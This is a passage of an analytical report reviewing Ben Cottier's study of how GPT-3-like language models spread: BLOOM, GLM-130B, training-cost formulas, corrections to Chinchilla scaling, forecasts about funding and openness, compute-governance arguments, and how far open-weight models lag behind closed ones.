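BLOOM has 176 billion parameters. According to *BLOOM* (2022), BigScience's paper on the model, more than 1,200 people registered for the collaboration and hundreds contributed directly. Stas Bekman, of the AI company Hugging Face, told Cottier that only a few dozen people were in the modelling group and probably three in engineering.

Two French public bodies, GENCI and CNRS, gave the project time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, a grant that Cottier values at about $3.4 million. He considers Hugging Face primarily responsible for starting the project and developing the model, and Bekman the leading contributor. *BLOOM* gives the company a less dominant role, reporting that the project began after the computing grant was awarded and that Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers founded it together. Cottier concedes elsewhere that academics and independent collaborators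 may have done most of the development.

The collaboration released BLOOM's weights, a 329-gigabyte file, under the Responsible AI License. Anyone could download them without approval, which made BLOOM more accessible than OPT-175B. But Cottier did not count BLOOM as an attempted replication of GPT-3, because its makers never described it as one and because they trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. English made up only about 30% of its 1.6 terabytes of training text.

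Cottier first estimated that BLOOM scored about two percentage points below GPT-3, with a 90% range of one to ten points. In January 2023 he lowered his assessment of both BLOOM and OPT-175B. BLOOM still counts as GPT-3-like under his definition, which depends on compute rather than scores. It is still evidence that a publicly funded collaboration could train a model of that size, but no longer that one had matched GPT-3's performance.

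### GLM-130B

Tsinghua University developed GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese. On 26 April 2022, the start-up Zhipu.AI agreed to sponsor the computing the developers needed, and they began training ten days later on 768 A100 chips. Zhipu.AI also sent staff to help evaluate the model. The project's leader had a post at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, and *GLM-130B* (2022) acknowledges support from China's national science foundation.

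GLM-130B's developers reported higher scores than GPT-3's on three evaluations, by about one, four and nine percentage points. Cottier suspected they had chosen flattering tests, but after a brief look at the model he still thought it was probably better than GPT-3 overall. The one-point lead is smaller than the margin he allowed for a replication. Jingfeng Yang is more sceptical. In *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* he questions whether GLM-130B matches GPT-3 across the wider range of tasks OpenAI used to test GPT-3.

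If Cottier was right, GLM-130B was nearly the first model to be both better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download. Its developers announced that the weights were publicly available, but Cottier found in October 2022 that people still had to apply for them. In November he was 90% confident that no model yet indisputably met both conditions.

### Who could build such a model?

Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model up to then had come from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million, either alone or with academics or a state body. He concluded that no university, independent group, very small company or state laboratory had built one alone.

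This seems correct for the models he found, and YaLM-100B fits too, since Yandex is a large company. But the claim is less informative than it sounds. Cottier counts a company as focusing on machine learning if it has a dedicated research team, as most large technology firms do. A model that costs millions of dollars to train also usually needs a backer with more than $10 million. Cottier found no financial information on Zhipu.AI, so he inferred that it had the money because it had paid for the computing.

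The result also depends on Cottier's minimum compute threshold. By his higher estimate, GPT-NeoX-20B used only 7% less compute than the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have included the model. It would have been an exception to the result, because its developer, EleutherAI, was independent and its sponsor, CoreWeave, had no machine-learning team of its own.

Clear exceptions came later, such as Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released in May 2023. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took 2.4E+23 FLOP, about three-quarters of GPT-3's total. Cottier had suggested that state laboratories might be able to build such models but that governments preferred to sponsor existing teams. Abu Dhabi built Falcon-40B in its own institute within nine months of the end of his survey.

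Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, then released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3E+24 FLOP, 20 times as much as GPT-3. Cottier's claim therefore describes the first two years after GPT-3, not a lasting limit on who can build such a model.

### The forecast on state funding

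In December 2022 Cottier gave a 10% chance that, within five years, a Western state agency would provide $10 million or more to an academic group to train a large language model. He called this an intuition informed by one example, the French grant for BLOOM.

Apertus probably meets the condition. Its Swiss developers used a public supercomputer, and Cottier counted computing time as funding for BLOOM. If the chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of about 990 teraflop/s, the main training run took about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would be worth about $11 million, just over the threshold.

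An American grant is well above it. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and NVIDIA $77 million, to a project to build open AI models for science. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, leads the project, with several universities as partners. It is unclear whether a non-profit institute counts as an academic group.

Two plausible cases in under three years suggest that Cottier's 10% estimate was too low, although one 10% forecast coming true is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. He did most of his research before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after which governments took much more interest in language models.

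### The forecast on publication

Cottier was 70% confident that, in each year from 2023 until transformative AI arrives, the three leading language model developers would be more closed on average than in 2022. He expected them to protect their lead and commercial property, avoid regulators' attention and worry about misuse. At the time, even the most secretive developers in his nine case studies described their models' architecture. He thought they did so partly to attract researchers, who like their work to be credible and reproducible.

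The leading labs soon stopped publishing such details. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, although it had published both for PaLM. Anyone trying to imitate GPT-4 therefore had much less information than Meta and EleutherAI had when they set out to copy GPT-3.

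However, Google has released the weights of its smaller Gemma models since 2024, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Neither company has released the weights of its strongest models. The forecast therefore holds for the most capable systems, but it is harder to judge across everything the companies release, because Cottier did not say how to average their decisions.

He also expected some developers to keep publishing their models for at least five years in reaction to the leaders' secrecy. Meta did so in July 2024, when it released the weights of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3.

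## What another GPT-3 would have cost, and the case for limiting compute

Cottier's estimates of $12 million for GPT-3's final run and $1.7 million for OPT-175B's apply to two particular companies. To judge who else could have built such a model by May 2022, he wrote a formula for a project's total computing budget:

B = K × Q × D × C / U

- B is the total computing budget.
- K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run. It rises with every experiment and failed attempt.
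- Q is the compute of the final run, here GPT-3's 3.14E+23 FLOP.
- D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays for computing.
- C is the list price of renting one FLOP on a chip running at full speed.
- U is hardware utilisation.

(C and D have other meanings in the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.)

At Google Cloud's list price for an A100, Q × C comes to about $0.82 million. That is what GPT-3's computation would have cost if every chip had always run at full speed and no experiments had been needed. Cottier groups the remaining terms into a "talent factor", U / (K × D). The budget is $0.82 million divided by that factor, so a team with a smaller budget needs a higher factor.

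| Budget | Factor needed | One way to reach it | Who Cottier thought could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | U = 0.5, K = 2, D = 0.3 (owns its chips) | Only top AI laboratories |
| $3 million | 0.27 | U = 0.4, K = 4, D = 0.35 (owns chips or rents for three years) | A start-up with $10 million and four engineers, each with a year's experience of billion-parameter models |
| $10 million | 0.082 | U = 0.3, K = 5, D = 0.63 (rents for one year) | Four people with two years of such experience between them |

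Cottier concluded that a leading laboratory would have needed about $2 million (90% CI: $0.5–5 million) to produce another GPT-3, and four moderately experienced people about $10 million ($3–30 million). He was more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI belonged in the first group. For Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu, he said only that his confidence was "more than 10%". The four people would probably have needed a sponsor, since he thought a team outside an industry laboratory could not afford $10 million.

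The name "talent factor" is slightly misleading because the factor includes the price of hardware. Between the $10 million and $1 million examples, better utilisation cuts the cost by a factor of 1.7, fewer experiments by 2.5, and cheaper chips by 2.1. The results depend heavily on Cottier's assumption that owning chips always cuts their cost by 70%. With Meta's 47% utilisation and his usual K of 3, the formula gives a budget of $5.2 million at list price and $1.6 million on owned chips. His $6 million estimate for the whole OPT-175B project is close to the list-price figure, so it can't be compared directly with the $2 million for a leading laboratory.

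EleutherAI's work gives a rough low-end comparison. Its GPT-NeoX-20B team reached 38% utilisation with a K of about 1.5. If it had matched those figures on a model of GPT-3's size, the budget at list price would have been $3.2 million, a third of what Cottier allowed for four people. But the team was already experienced and, by Stella Biderman's account, probably lucky, while Cottier's larger budget allows for people who are still learning.

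Cottier acknowledged that the formula is too simple. Utilisation doesn't rise in proportion to experience, his real cases don't closely match the hypothetical ones, and the formula leaves out time and the difficulty of setting up an organisation. He was 70% confident in its broad implications, to within a factor of two in the budget and the talent required.

It also leaves out salaries. Rethink Priorities' summary of the series estimates that labour for an average project cost $1.7 million and that compute cost 16 times as much (90% CI: 3 to 81 times). If a laboratory needed only $2 million of compute, staff would cost nearly as much.

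### A smaller model trained on more text

All these figures assume that a copy needs as much compute as the original. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann published evidence that it doesn't. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that developers had been making their models too large for the text they used. One of their results was a formula for a model's loss, or prediction error:

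L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that remains at any scale. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Cottier calculated a loss of 2.0025 for GPT-3. The second term contributes about 0.06 of this and the third about 0.25, so a lack of training text limited GPT-3 much more than a lack of parameters did.

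Cottier then looked for the model that would match GPT-3's predicted loss with the least compute. For any amount of compute, some split between parameters and training tokens gives the lowest predicted loss. He reduced the compute until that loss equaled GPT-3's, and arrived at 15 billion parameters, 1.17 trillion tokens and 1.05E+23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. He estimated that the final training run would cost $290,000 for a developer with its own hardware and $960,000 for one renting at list price.

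The formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding the constants for publication had made the errors worse. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The last two rows of the table below are this report's own calculations, which use Cottier's procedure with constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*. Neither source gives these results.

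| Constants used | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Saving on GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, rounded (Cottier) | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05E+23 FLOP | 3 times |
| DeepMind's, unrounded | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.3E+23 FLOP | 2.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' | 41 billion | 780 billion | 1.9E+23 FLOP | 1.6 times |

With the corrected constants, the saving falls from threefold to about 1.6-fold. That figure is approximate because the new constants have sizeable standard errors. But they imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while Cottier's solution has 78. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's general advice still held when the method was perturbed.

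The correction matters for Cottier's view that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by December 2022. By his figures, replicating GPT-3 would have required a model smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B and only 13% more compute than his higher estimate for that model. By the corrected figures, it would have required twice the parameters and twice the compute.

Matching GPT-3's loss also doesn't guarantee matching its performance, because, as Cottier noted, the link between loss and performance on particular tasks is complicated. In support of his method, he pointed out that Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher with the same compute, and that Amazon's AlexaTM 20B, which is close to his recipe, beat GPT-3 on two benchmarks. But he came to think OPT-175B was significantly worse than GPT-3, even though the two have the same number of parameters and training tokens and the formula therefore predicts the same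 loss for both.

The formula doesn't account for the quality of the text, which is a serious gap because the cheaper recipe saves compute by using more text. Even 780 billion tokens is more than four times the size of Meta's corpus, and the quality of that corpus is the most plausible reason OPT-175B fell short. Cottier thought collecting the text was a much smaller obstacle than compute or engineering.

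### Twenty more developers by August 2024

Cottier used the threefold saving to forecast how many more developers would build GPT-3-like models. He assumed that money is distributed so unequally that cutting the cost to a third would let about ten times as many developers afford it. Roughly ten had built such models between May 2020 and August 2022, which suggested 100 more by August 2024 if talent were no barrier. He reduced this to 20 based on his intuition about how much talent would limit developers.

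The best available counts are of models, not developers. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a survey that Cottier helped research, found 81 models above 1E+23 FLOP, the minimum he had used. Developers published 21 of them in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Another 86 may have passed the threshold, but their developers had not released enough detail to confirm it. By October 2024, two months after the forecast's end date, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 confirmed models and 94 likely ones. Of these 221, 198 were language models.

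The figure of 20 additional developers was probably too low, because they and the original ten would have had to average more than six language models each. A few companies did produce many, including Meta, which had released a dozen downloadable ones by April 2024, but newcomers such as DeepSeek and Baichuan had had little time to do so. The comparison is rough because the lists also include mixture-of-experts models, which Cottier's definition excludes. Counting models can't show whether the number of additional developers was closer to 100.

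The reasoning behind the forecast was wrong, even if the forecast was roughly right. With the corrected saving of 1.6 times, Cottier's rule gives about 28 more developers before any allowance for talent. Epoch AI attributes the growth to rising investment and more cost-effective hardware, and Cottier's calculation included neither.

### From a two-year delay to limits on compute

Cottier's main policy conclusion is that limiting access to compute is a promising way to limit the harms of diffusion. He reasoned as follows:

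1. Developers badly wanted models like GPT-3. Meta and the backers of BLOOM spent millions of dollars on them.
2. Even so, about two years passed before anyone widely released the weights of one.
3. The cost of compute must therefore have stopped most of those who would have released one sooner.
4. More compute has been central to improving AI, so it will remain the largest barrier until transformative AI arrives.

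Cottier ranked talent as the second barrier. He considered compute easier to govern than data or algorithms, and more deserving of attention. He proposed no controls on chips because other researchers had already explored them, so his proposals concerned data and algorithms. For example, he suggested that the owners of large datasets let outsiders train models on them without handing over the data.

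There is good evidence for the third step, since GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and GLM-130B all relied on sponsored computing. But the delay has other causes too. By the time Meta released OPT-175B, several companies already had GPT-3-like models and had chosen not to release the weights. The need for compute explains why so few developers were in a position to make that choice, but it doesn't explain why these companies decided against release. And by Cottier's own account, a lack of compute was not what held DeepMind and Google back.

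Cottier's argument that data was not a serious obstacle is weaker. He reasoned that data was cheap, and estimated that producing GPT-3's training text cost $660,000 (90% CI: $270,000 to $1.3 million). But that estimate covers only unprocessed text, not the filtering and selection that may explain why Meta's OPT-175B performed worse than GPT-3. Meta's result suggests that a developer with enough compute could still fail to match GPT-3.

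Rethink Priorities' summary more carefully attributes the slow spread to a combination of very expensive training and developers not publishing the weights of existing models. Cottier expected diffusion to be harder to limit if either changed.

#### Is one model enough to go on?

One commenter asked how much the conclusions depended on the choice of GPT-3. The commenter pointed out that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, image generators from developers with far fewer resources, had soon achieved results similar to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They also recalled that other developers had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, more quickly.

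Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion took about 5E+22 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Its developers also used A100s, which he considered up to six times as efficient as GPT-3's V100s, so he estimated that Stable Diffusion was about 36 times cheaper to train than the original GPT-3. He also noted that GPT-3 had needed about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2, and that OpenAI had released no smaller versions of GPT-3.

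The factor of 36 exaggerates the difference. Anyone copying GPT-3 in 2022 could also use A100s, as Meta did, so better chips can't explain why image generators spread faster than language models then. The remaining factor of six, in compute, fits Cottier's view that cheaper models spread faster, but it also means that the two-year delay applies to models as expensive as GPT-3, not to AI models in general.

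Cottier guessed that if his cases did not generalise at all, his probabilities for the broader claims would change by 20 percentage points on average. That is a small change for losing all the evidence from the case studies, which suggests that much of his confidence came from elsewhere. He said that many of his main conclusions rest on logical argument and intuition.

#### The cost of using a model

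Cottier originally had another reason to focus on development. He estimated that the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million in computing, about 20% of the cost of developing one (90% CI: 10–68%). He therefore saw development as the harder step and the better place to intervene.

In February 2023 he withdrew that comparison. He now thought the most commercially successful language models use much more compute in deployment than in development. Facebook had reported that 70% of the power capacity of its AI systems went to running finished models, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. Google had estimated that running models used about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy. According to one industry analysis, running ChatGPT cost more every week than training it had.

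Cottier still favoured intervening in development. A developer has to pay for nearly all of a training run before it has a usable model, whereas it can start deployment small and expand as demand grows. This is a sound argument about who can enter the field. But the new figures also mean that a chip shortage would limit how widely a developer could offer a model after training it, an effect that the original estimate had made look unimportant.

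### Matching an old model and keeping up with the newest

In a later comment, Cottier wrote that he did not expect developers with fewer resources to be the first to advance the most important capabilities, but that the cost of any given system falls over time. He expected that by 2030 the newest models would cost far more than anyone except large technology companies, heavily funded laboratories and states could afford. He was unsure how far spending would rise, and thought even the biggest developers might be unwilling to spend $100 million on computing for a final training run by then.

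Spending rose faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the cost of training the largest models has grown by a factor of 2.4 each year, and the most advanced now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Meanwhile, training a model of GPT-3's scale became cheap. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 1E+23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 prices. Of the downloadable models they found, 86% were trained with less than 1E+24 FLOP.

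The widening gap in cost did not keep the newest capabilities from the public for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. By comparison, GPT-3 had no widely available open-weight equivalent for about two years.

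Other measures show longer delays. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed on tests of hacking and related skills like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, put the gap at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public scores may therefore overstate the abilities of open-weight models, much as OPT-175B's scores looked better than the model seemed to its users.

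On any of these measures, the delay is much shorter than it was for GPT-3. This counts against Cottier's expectation that future leading models would be at least as hard to replicate. It is weaker evidence against the importance of compute, because a company such as Amazon has plenty of it. The clearest change is in the second half of his combination, as developers with the resources to come close to the leaders now publish their weights, which gives everyone else the model without paying to train it. Limits on compute can then slow diffusion only if they constrain the few developers who would otherwise publish.

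Better algorithms also make models more capable for the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same training compute, so even in 2022 the compute used in the final training run was an imperfect guide to a model's capability. A fixed cap on compute would therefore permit more capable models as algorithms improved.

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation that was absent from Cottier's cases. Keeping the weights private does not prevent this, because competitors can collect training data through the same API that customers use. Limits on chips would make distillation more expensive but would not prevent it.
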